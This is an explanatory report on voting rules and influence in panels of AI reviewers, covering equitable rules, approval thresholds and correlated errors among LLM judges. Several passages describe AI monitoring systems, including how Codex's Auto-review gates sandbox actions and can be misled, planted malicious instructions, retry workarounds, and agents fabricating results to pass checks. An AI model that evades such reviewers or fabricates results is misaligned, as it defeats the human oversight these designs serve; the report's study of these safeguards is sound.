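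The size of the smallest winning coalition does not determine how many such coalitions there are. On a panel of 25, nine reviewers can win under both the row-and-column rule and a division into five groups of five. But only 25 sets of nine can do so under the row-and-column rule, compared with 10,000 in the grouped panel (own calculation). If nine reviewers chosen at random err together, they are therefore 400 times as likely to decide the outcome in the grouped panel. An attacker who can choose which reviewers to target needs only one such set under either rule.

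This weakness of the grid barely affects the Banzhaf index. If all voting patterns are equally likely, a minority wins under the row-and-column rule in only about 0.1% of them, and each member's index is 0.1611, compared with 0.1612 under simple majority (own calculation).

### Equal roles for pairs and larger sets

An operator could also ask for equal roles for pairs or larger sets of reviewers. *Equitable voting rules* calls a rule k-equitable if a harmless relabelling can move any k members, in any order, into the places of any other k. Ordinary equitable rules are the case k = 1, and anonymous rules are the case k = n. The nine-member grouped rule is not 2-equitable. Reviewers 1 and 2 share a group and reviewers 1 and 4 do not, so no harmless relabelling can move the first pair into the places of the second.

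Equality between pairs is usually enough to restore simple majority. Among panel sizes up to n, the share that allow any other 2-equitable, neutral and positively responsive rule approaches zero as n grows. A panel of seven is one exception. If the reviewers sit in a circle, a rule can let three of them win together when they occupy seats 1, 2 and 4, or any rotation of that pattern. Each pair of reviewers belongs to exactly one of the seven winning triples, and any two triples share exactly one reviewer. The rule is 2-equitable, yet three reviewers can defeat four. A similar rule for 13 reviewers lets four defeat nine.

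At k = 6 there are no exceptions, and simple majority is the only rule left for any panel size. The only collections of relabellings that can send any six members to any other six are the set of all relabellings and the half of it made up of even permutations. Both can move any coalition of less than half the panel onto members outside it. Such a coalition therefore can't win, because there would then be two winning coalitions with no member in common, which is impossible.

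The result about six members relies on the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof. AI agents directed by engineers and mathematicians produced it in 24 days.

### Isbell's problem

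In 1960, the mathematician John Isbell studied which even panels allow a monotone, neutral and resolute rule that gives every member the same role.

A tie can be unavoidable when six reviewers sit in a circle with nobody in the center. Suppose rotating the votes by a half-turn never changes the verdict, and each reviewer votes the opposite way from the reviewer across the circle. The half-turn then reverses every vote. The verdict must stay the same under the rotation, but a neutral rule must also reverse the verdict when every vote is reversed. Only a tie meets both requirements.

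The same contradiction arises whenever a harmless relabelling moves every reviewer and returns them all to their places after being repeated 2, 4, 8 or some other power of two times. The reviewers then move in loops of even length. If they vote alternately yes and no around each loop, applying the relabelling once reverses every vote.

A suitable rule exists if no harmless relabelling turns a coalition of exactly half the panel into its complement. The designer lets every majority win and sorts the half-panel coalitions into families, putting two coalitions in the same family when a harmless relabelling turns one into the other. No family contains both a coalition and its complement, so the families come in opposite pairs, and the designer can let one family in each pair win. The proof in *Permutation groups, derangements and connections* turns Isbell's problem into a question about permutation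 groups, which are collections of relabellings closed under combination and reversal. An equitable rule exists for n members exactly when some permutation group can move any member to any other but contains no relabelling that turns a half-panel coalition into its complement.

A panel whose size is a power of 2 cannot have equal roles, because it cannot even have equal influence at every approval rate. Cameron, Frankl and Kantor also ruled out equal roles for panels of 12, 24, 48 and every further doubling. A panel of 12 can still have equal influence at every approval rate, using Dhar and colleagues' round-table construction.

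Many other even sizes do work. *Smallest cyclically covering subspaces of F_q^n, and lower bounds in Isbell's conjecture* (Cameron, Ellis and Raynaud, 2018) gives a construction which implies that members can have equal roles when the panel size is twice an odd number from 3 upward or four times an odd number from 5 upward. Together, these results settle every even size below 40. Equal roles are possible for 6, 10, 14, 18, 20, 22, 26, 28, 30, 34, 36 and 38 members, and impossible for 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 (own calculation).

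Grouping gives simple rules for some of these sizes. For 18 reviewers, an operator can form three groups of six, use the round-table rule within each group and follow the majority of the groups. This rule never ties and gives all 18 reviewers the same role. Grouping by sixes does not work for 12, because the two groups can disagree.

Isbell conjectured that doubling any odd number b enough times gives a panel size that allows no equitable rule, and that all further doublings also give such sizes. The results for powers of 2 and for 12, 24 and 48 prove this for b = 1 and b = 3. *Derangements in intransitive groups* (2026) proves a related statement in linear algebra, but the conjecture is still open. Cameron proposed a stronger version, which also covers powers of other primes, as a route to a proof, but Crestani and Spiga showed that it is false for odd primes.

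### Grouping reviewers by model family

Whether grouping makes a panel safer depends on which reviewers err together. Suppose nine reviewers run on three models, three on each, and each reviewer misjudges 10% of proposals. The table shows how often the panel reaches the wrong verdict in two cases (own calculation). In the first, all errors are independent. In the second, all three reviewers on one model misjudge the proposal, and the other six err independently.

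| Rule | Independent errors | One model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of nine | 0.09% | 11.4% |
| One group per model | 0.23% | 5.5% |
| One reviewer from each model in every group | 0.23% | 9.5% |

The nine reviewers have equal formal influence under all three rules: a simple majority, a majority of three groups sorted by model, and a majority of three groups that mix the models. If errors are independent, simple majority is the most accurate. If one model fails, grouping by model halves the error rate, because the failure affects only one group's verdict, which the panel can overrule if the other two groups are both right. Mixing the models lets the failure weaken all three groups.

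Grouping by model protects less well against errors shared across models. If two reviewers on one model and two on another misjudge the same proposal, the grouped panel is certain to be wrong. Under simple majority, the panel would still reach the right verdict if the remaining five reviewers were all right, which would happen 59% of the time.

Cross-committee consensus has a similar weakness. Suppose 25 reviewers form a five-by-five grid, where each row runs on one model and each column shares a specialism and instructions. One faulty model and one faulty set of instructions can then make a full row and a full column vote the wrong way, and these nine reviewers decide the verdict. With the same nine errors and a 10% error rate for the other 16 reviewers, a simple majority would be wrong about 7% of the time (own calculation).

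In practice, the groups may also differ in size. Suppose five of nine reviewers run on one model, three on a second and one on a third. Under simple majority, the five decide every verdict if they always vote alike. If the panel instead follows the majority of the three models, no single model's reviewers can decide the verdict alone. Each reviewer's formal influence is then 3/16 in the group of five, 1/4 in the group of three and 1/2 for the lone reviewer (own calculation). A mistake by the lone reviewer affects the verdict as much as a mistake shared by all five reviewers on the first model.

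## Committees that refuse unless enough reviewers approve

An operator who is willing to refuse every doubtful proposal can give all reviewers equal influence on a panel of any size. The operator only has to set the number of approvals a proposal needs and refuse any proposal that gets fewer. Several AI review systems from 2026 work this way. The bias toward refusal makes sense when an agent can retry a refused action in another form but nobody can undo an approved one, such as deleting a database.

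### One reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

The simplest system has a single reviewer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. It needs permission for anything else. Users once had to either approve each request themselves or remove the restrictions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option called Auto-review, in which a separate Codex agent decides on each request by considering what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effects.

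In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or about 99%, and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

Many of the requests are for ordinary network calls or simple scripts, so an approval rate of 99% does not mean that the reviewer is careless. Real traffic contains few dangerous requests, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on artificial ones. It denied 90.3% of the actions in which an overeager agent would have transferred data unintentionally, weakened security or done something irreversible. It also denied 99.3% of the actions caused by malicious instructions planted in the agent's material. The second figure falls to 90.2% if the test includes destructive deletions and data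 tampering, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to block. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer judges only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, not the actions that the agent takes inside it.

A lone reviewer is decisive on every request it receives. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the same reviewer assesses the retry. It considers the user's approval but can still deny the action if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

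### Committees in which one vote can stop the work

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, present Paimon, a system of AI agents that simulates materials atom by atom. Two critics, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5, check each piece of work before an agent submits a simulation or reports a result. Each critic reads the agent's full history and casts one of four votes:

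- Pass, if the agent has followed its instructions and the critic finds no error
- Concern, if there may be a problem
- Reject, if there is a definite error
- Malicious, if the agent knows that it has failed and fabricates results to get past automatic checks

The work fails if any critic votes Malicious. Otherwise, it goes back for revision if any critic votes Reject or more than half vote Concern, and it passes if neither happens. With two critics, one Concern vote is exactly half, so both must vote Concern to stop the work over a possible error, whereas one Reject vote is enough to stop it over a definite error.

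The two critics have equal roles because the verdict depends only on the votes, not on who casts them. Each can change the verdict unless the other has voted Malicious (own calculation). Adding the committee raised the share of correct simulation scripts from 72% to 95% on a heat conduction task, and from 19% to 34% on a harder task about depositing copper on a surface. Both comparisons are with a system that has no critics, so they do not show how much the second critic adds.

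A design for mobile networks goes further and requires every vote to be an approval. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, consider AI agents that propose changes such as putting a radio cell to sleep to save energy. A control program checks each proposal and consults specialized verifiers when it needs more evidence. For energy saving, one verifier checks network load and another checks the service level promised to customers. A single veto rejects the proposal without involving a human, even if the other verifier approves. If no verifier vetoes it but at least one withholds approval, a human decides.

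Vetoes suit verifiers that check different things. If the neighboring cells cannot take over a sleeping cell's traffic, approval from a verifier that checked something else is no reason to proceed. Under majority rule, several such verifiers could outvote the only one that had looked at the problem. However, a veto lets one faulty verifier block every change. Liu and colleagues assume that no verifier acts maliciously, and they simulated the verifiers' votes in their tests, so it remains unknown how often real verifiers would block harmless changes.

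### Two people for a biometric match

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule for human reviewers of remote biometric identification, which includes systems that compare faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organization that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

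The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same date and lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

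Article 14(5) sets a minimum number of confirmations but doesn't limit how many people the organization may ask. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, independently of the others. If the organization asks two people and requires both to confirm a match, it will act on 1% of false matches. If it asks five and requires only two confirmations, it will act on 8.1% (own calculation). A fixed number of approvals therefore offers less protection as the panel grows, though it is unclear whether a regulator would accept the second arrangement.

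### Equal influence at every panel size

Under a k-of-n rule, a panel of n members approves a proposal if at least k of them do, and otherwise refuses it. Unanimity is the case k = n, and simple majority on an odd-sized panel is the case k = (n + 1)/2. Every k-of-n rule is anonymous, so it gives all members equal influence.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem for panels of two, four and eight, which covers only neutral rules. A k-of-n rule is neutral only if it is simple majority on an odd panel.

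A rule that favors refusal does not necessarily reduce members' average influence. On a panel of four that needs three approvals, a member is decisive when exactly two of the other three approve. This happens in three of the eight possible cases, so each member's Banzhaf index is 3/8. If a chair chosen from the four breaks ties instead, the members' indices are unequal but still average 3/8 (own calculation).

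A fixed threshold also works when votes are missing. If a panel of five needs three approvals and one model does not answer in time, the operator can keep the threshold at three and treat the missing vote as a refusal. The remaining four reviewers then each have an index of 3/8, the same as on the full panel (own calculation).

### How influence depends on the approval rate

The Banzhaf index assumes that reviewers approve half of all proposals, which is far from the 99% in OpenAI's sample. To allow for other rates, suppose each reviewer approves with probability p, independently of the others. A given reviewer is decisive when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 approve, because one more approval then reaches the threshold. There are C(n−1, k−1) ways to choose which of the others approve. Each reviewer's influence is therefore

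C(n−1, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k).

With three reviewers, this equals 2p(1 − p) under majority rule and p² under unanimity (own calculation):

| Approval rate | Majority (2 of 3) | Unanimity (3 of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5000 | 0.2500 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 0.4444 | 0.4444 |
| 0.90 | 0.1800 | 0.8100 |
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 0.9801 |

On a panel of three, reviewers with an approval rate of 1/2 have twice as much influence under majority rule as under unanimity. At an approval rate of 0.99, they have about 50 times as much influence under unanimity as under majority rule. Any two reviewers then nearly always approve, so the third reviewer's vote rarely matters under majority rule but can nearly always block the proposal under unanimity.

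These figures depend on the votes being independent, which is unrealistic even for reviewers that make unrelated mistakes. Suppose 1% of proposals are dangerous, and each reviewer approves 10% of the dangerous ones and 99.9% of the harmless ones. The overall approval rate is still 99%, but one reviewer's refusal is evidence that the proposal is dangerous, so the others are more likely to refuse it too. Influence under majority rule falls from 0.0198 to about 0.0038, while under unanimity it rises slightly to 0.988 (own calculation).

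For dangerous proposals alone, the order reverses again, with a reviewer's influence at 0.18 under majority rule and 0.01 under unanimity. The low figure is good news, because it means another reviewer has usually already blocked the proposal. Nearly all of a reviewer's influence under unanimity is therefore over harmless proposals, which it can only block by mistake. Reviewers that also share errors, as copies of one model may, depart even further from the formula.

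### The power to prevent and the power to initiate

The formula gives the probability that a reviewer's vote matters, but it doesn't distinguish the power to block a proposal from the power to get one passed. The sociologist James Coleman introduced separate measures for the two in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), which appeared in a book in 1971. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) applies these measures to the International Monetary Fund and the EU Council of Ministers.

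The power of a panel to act is the share of all voting patterns in which it approves. A member's power to prevent action is the share of those approvals that the member could have turned into a refusal by switching votes. The power to initiate action is the share of refusals that the member could have turned into an approval. On a panel of three, the values are as follows (own calculation):

| Approvals needed | Panel's power to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Banzhaf index |
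|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/8 | 1/7 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 |

On a panel of three, each reviewer has the same Banzhaf index whether a proposal needs one approval or three, but the two rules have opposite weaknesses. If one approval is enough, an attacker can get a harmful action approved by fooling one reviewer. If all three must approve, the attacker has to fool all of them, but someone who wants to block useful work needs to influence only one.

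Barua, Chakravarty and Roy (2007), in *On the Coleman Indices of Voting Power*, prove how the powers to prevent and to initiate are related. Whenever the other members' votes leave a reviewer decisive, there is one voting pattern in which the panel approves and the reviewer could have prevented it, and one in which the panel refuses and the reviewer could have initiated approval. The two powers therefore have the same numerator. The denominator is the number of patterns in which the panel approves for the power to prevent, and the number in which it refuses for the power to initiate. Under simple majority on an odd panel these numbers are equal, so the two powers are equal.

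Coleman cautioned that the power a member has under the rules is not enough to predict behavior. Under a unanimity rule, a reviewer that approves everything has full power to prevent action but never uses it.

### What vetoes cost

A higher threshold stops more dangerous actions and also more harmless ones. To compare the two effects, take 100,000 proposals, of which 1,000 are dangerous. As before, each reviewer approves 10% of the dangerous proposals and 99.9% of the harmless ones, and reviewers err independently within each group. The 10% figure is close to the share of overeager actions that Auto-review missed, and the other rates are only assumptions (own calculation):

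| Rule | Dangerous proposals approved | Harmless proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 100 | 99 |
| 1 of 3 | 271 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 28 | 0.3 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 297 |

Majority rule produces fewer dangerous approvals and fewer wrong refusals than a single reviewer. Requiring unanimity instead prevents another 27 dangerous approvals but causes about 296 more wrong refusals, or about 11 for each dangerous approval prevented. Unanimity is therefore worthwhile if the average dangerous action does more than 11 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Leaking passwords or deleting data easily does that much harm, but a mistake that someone can quickly undo does not.

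When approval must be unanimous, larger panels refuse more harmless proposals. If each reviewer independently refuses 1% of them, a panel of three refuses 3% and a panel of ten refuses 9.6% (own calculation).

How much harm a refusal does depends on what happens next. Codex often finds another route after a denial, so many refusals do little harm. In a mobile network, however, doing nothing can also be harmful, because refusing a change protects the network but leaves the original problem unsolved, as Liu and colleagues point out. In their radio emulation, some commands failed because the network's settings had changed since the approval. Immediately sending a new request raised the share of commands that arrived on time from 77.3% to 89.9%. No verifier had vetoed these commands, but the result shows that an easy way to try again can undo much of the harm refusals do.

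Easy retries weaken the threshold, though. If a reviewer approves 10% of dangerous proposals and an agent can submit the same proposal three times, the chance that it gets approved is 27.1%, assuming the attempts are independent (own calculation). The chance would be the same with three such reviewers, each voting independently, if only one had to approve. OpenAI limits this risk in Codex by interrupting the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. It also instructs the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround.

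Better evidence can reduce both harmful approvals and needless refusals, which changing the threshold cannot do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox and shows a single AI approver what the command did. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the earlier state. To test Caper, they hid destructive code inside tools that harmless-looking commands would run, and paired each of the 102 dangerous tasks with a safe task that used the same command. Caper let harm occur in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems, and blocked 1.0% of the safe ones. Approvers that saw only the text tended to block the dangerous and safe versions alike. Three such approvers could all fail to tell the two versions apart, and no threshold would correct that.

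### A human who breaks ties

If a panel of four AI reviewers refers tied proposals to a human instead of refusing them, the human is in effect a fifth voter under simple majority rule. All five therefore have a Banzhaf index of 3/8, even though the human votes only after a tie (own calculation).

At realistic approval rates, the human rarely has to break a tie. If each AI reviewer independently approves 99% of proposals, a two-two split occurs about six times in 10,000. If the human would also approve 99% of proposals, each AI reviewer has the same influence as the human. But if the human would approve only half of them, each AI reviewer's influence rises to about 0.015, which is 25 times that of the human (own calculation). This is because changing an approval to a refusal can turn a three-one majority into a tie, and the human may well refuse the proposal.

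An operator who wants the human to do more can refer every disagreement instead of only ties. At the same approval rate, the human would see about 394 proposals in 10,000 (own calculation). The extra work may make the human less careful. Wu and colleagues describe how frequent requests tire people out, and cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. Most of those prompts may well deserve approval, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But if a human approves every tied proposal without reading it, the panel of four needs only two approvals, rather than the three it needs if the human refuses every tie.

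## Nine AI judges worth about two independent votes

Most of the error rates so far were calculated by assuming that reviewers err independently, but AI models' errors are correlated, even when different companies built the models. A panel of nine may therefore be no more reliable than its best member. Shared errors can also make influence unequal. If two of three reviewers usually agree, the third can have almost no influence, even though each has one vote.

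### The nine judges and their task

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers call models "judges" when they use them to grade or classify text.

In two of the three main datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two observations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, in equal numbers from those with high, medium and low agreement among human labelers. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

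### The effective number of votes

Kohli marked every answer as right or wrong and calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated. If r is the average correlation over all pairs, the effective number of votes on a panel of k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The formula comes from survey sampling. If each judge's errors are rescaled to have a variance of 1, the average error of k independent judges has a variance of 1/k. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of r, the variance is [k + k(k − 1)r] / k², or [1 + (k − 1)r] / k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would have this same variance. It is k when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1.

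On MNLI, the average correlation between judges, r, was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/r, or about 2.56. Groups of five of the nine judges were worth an average of 1.96 independent votes.

The results were similar on the other datasets, and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two AI responses:

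| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels, or adding randomness to the answers hardly changed the result on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

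Some correlation is inevitable because some questions are harder than others. Kohli allowed for this by estimating each judge's error pattern separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, then simulating independent votes with those patterns. The last column gives the simulated panels' accuracy. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what AI models find difficult. Dividing the MNLI items into ten difficulty levels instead of three raised the share of the accuracy gap that difficulty explained from 6.8% to only 13.5%.

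### When all nine are wrong

All nine judges were right on 290 of the MNLI items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. An operator who treated these unanimous verdicts as nearly certain would have accepted a wrong answer about 9% of the time.

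Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity is not the whole explanation, because the judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

A simple statistical model reproduces the MNLI results well. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used it to predict the accuracy of panels made by asking one model the same question several times. Each item has its own probability q that a judge will answer it correctly, and q follows a beta distribution across items with parameters ps and (1 − p)s. Here p is the judges' average accuracy, r is the correlation between judges, and s = 1/r − 1. A high correlation makes s small, so most items are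 either easy for every judge or hard for every judge. On two datasets, allowing for correlation reduced the typical prediction error from 8 or 9 percentage points to less than one.

Kohli's judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. With this figure and r = 0.391, the model predicts that the majority would be right 71% of the time, with all nine judges right on 288 items and all nine wrong on 47 (own calculation). The majority was actually right 72.0% of the time, with all nine judges right on 290 items and all nine wrong on 51.

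The panel had little or no advantage over its best member because weaker judges with similar errors could outvote that member. Removing any one of six particular judges would have made the MNLI panel more accurate, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro would have raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. However, an operator needs correct answers for a sample of cases to find out which judge is best.

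### Newer and larger panels

Stronger models have since replaced most of those Kohli tested, but the result has held up. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three main datasets. By Kohli's formula, the 32 judges were worth 1.97 independent votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI.

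These figures imply average correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, all higher than in Kohli's panel (own calculation). The newer models may make more similar errors, but the larger panel also has more models from the same company, including five from OpenAI and four from Google.

The number of effective votes also depends on what the panel is for. Kohli's formula counts only whether an answer is wrong, so it treats two judges who make different mistakes on the same item as agreeing. Li and colleagues also compared the panel's votes with the full spread of the 100 human answers. The 32 judges matched that spread about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. They were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people when measured by how varied their deviations from that spread were. The error-based count is the most relevant for a panel that must approve or refuse, because there is only one way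 to be wrong about each proposal.

Voting can still improve accuracy when the effective number of votes is low, because it can correct errors that the judges do not share. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labeling for online shopping, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges, with an average error correlation of 0.36. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than every individual judge. Voting helps most when no judge is much better than the rest.

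### Why different models make the same mistakes

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's MNLI test, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

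*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. One of its datasets contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared origins. An operator who picks the most accurate models may therefore also be picking models with similar faults.

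Shared errors also matter when a reviewer resembles the agent whose work it checks. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company as the judge.

Consulting another reviewer after a mistaken refusal may not help either. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each employer interview the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model ranked highest. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3% (own calculation).

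Different kinds of models can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer but write no text. The researchers gave three ordinary language models the 84 rating tasks on which Jev was most confidently wrong. Of the resulting 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's error, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

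As with Kohli's data, many of these errors concerned cases on which people disagreed. Human raters had split on 62 of the 72 cases that more than one person had rated. Still, these errors limit how much a second opinion can help. The researchers tried letting a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and passing the rest to an ordinary language model of the same price class. This improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence cutoff. Jev's confident errors were never passed on, and the other models would mostly have made the same ones.

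Copies of one model are even less independent. Yang and colleagues repeatedly sampled models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on a set of difficult comparisons and found error correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Taking five votes instead of one from the smallest model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. At a correlation of 0.95, five copies are worth 1.04 independent votes (own calculation).

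### Rules that allow for shared errors

Instead of replacing the judges, an operator could count their votes differently. Kohli tried an established method that estimates each judge's error rates without knowing the correct answers, and another that weights judges by their past accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges. A third method reduced the weight of judges with similar errors. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. (When accuracy weights are a good idea is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

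Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges, not in how a panel combines their votes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had more success with rules that make use of the pattern of agreement. An Ising model is a tool from physics, originally for magnets that tend to align with one another. Let x(j) = 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For each possible correct answer, the model makes the probability of a pattern of votes proportional to

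exp[Σ h(j) × x(j) + Σ W(j,k) × x(j) × x(k)],

where the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. The number h(j) describes how readily judge j votes yes, and W(j,k) is positive when judges j and k tend to vote yes together. Comparing the probabilities for the two possible answers gives the verdict.

If the W values are the same whichever answer is correct, the pair terms cancel and the best rule is a weighted vote, with weights that account for duplicated opinions. If they differ, agreement between two judges is evidence about which answer is correct, so the rule must also count pairs of votes.

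Balasubramanian and colleagues tested these rules with six judges, including two Claude and two Llama models. The rules learned from the judges' votes alone, without seeing the correct answers:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Ising, same W | Ising, different W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
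| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

On the first task, the more flexible rule halved the error rate of simple majority. The tasks differed from Kohli's, and the comparison leaves out the best single judge, which often beat the panel in Kohli's tests. But the results suggest that Kohli's conclusion is too strong. The effective number of votes measures how much the average vote varies, and the pattern of votes can contain information that is lost in averaging.

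Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an extreme example in which each judge votes yes half the time, whatever the correct answer. If the correct answer is yes, the judges tend to vote alike, sometimes nearly all yes and sometimes nearly all no. If it is no, their votes scatter. A single vote is uninformative, so a rule that assumes independence ignores the votes altogether. But with enough judges, the amount of agreement reveals the answer almost perfectly.

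A review panel could hardly use such a rule, because nearly unanimous approval and nearly unanimous refusal would lead to the same verdict. The rule is neither neutral nor monotone. Rules that exploit dependence can therefore be accurate but make it hard to tell what effect a vote for approval has.

Choosing members carefully is simpler. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced one or two of them. In every dataset, they found a swap that made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. These gains may be smaller on new items, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same ones.

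Another option is to stop relying on votes when the judges' agreement is suspect. *JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often judges miss the same false factual claims and further checks risky approvals against evidence.

### How often the judges were decisive

When judges share errors, their votes split less evenly, so a single vote decides the verdict less often. On 116 of Kohli's 1,000 MNLI items, the judges split five to four between two answers. Any of the five could have changed the verdict by switching to the other answer, so the average judge was decisive on 0.116 × 5/9, or 6.4%, of items. Another 45 items had close three-way splits. Even if every judge had been decisive on all of those, the average would be 10.9%, compared with a formal influence of 27.3% on a panel of nine (own calculation).

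Part of the difference arises because the judges were better than chance. If nine independent judges choose between two answers and are each right 67.5% of the time, each is decisive in 16.2% of cases. The rest arises because the judges tend to be right or wrong together (own calculation).

Judges whose votes are correlated still have equal influence if every pair is equally similar. Under the Shapley-Shubik assumption of a shared approval rate, for example, each of nine members has an influence of 1/9. That assumption implies a correlation of exactly 1/3 between any two votes (own calculation), which is close to the average error correlation that Kohli measured. But the correlations for Kohli's individual pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, and judges have unequal influence when some pairs are more similar than others.

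### Two similar reviewers and a third

Suppose reviewers A, B and C decide by simple majority, and each approves half of all proposals. A and B agree 90% of the time, and C votes independently of both. Each has a formal influence of 1/2.

Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, computes a reviewer's real influence by adding up the probabilities of the voting patterns in which that reviewer is decisive. Zwillinger (2013), in *Voting Power of Teams Working Together*, similarly extends the Banzhaf index to teams whose members tend to vote together.

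Under simple majority, a panel member decides the outcome when the other two disagree. B and C disagree half the time, so A's real influence is 0.5. A and C also disagree half the time, so B's real influence is 0.5 too. But A and B disagree only 10% of the time, so C's real influence is 0.1 (own calculation).

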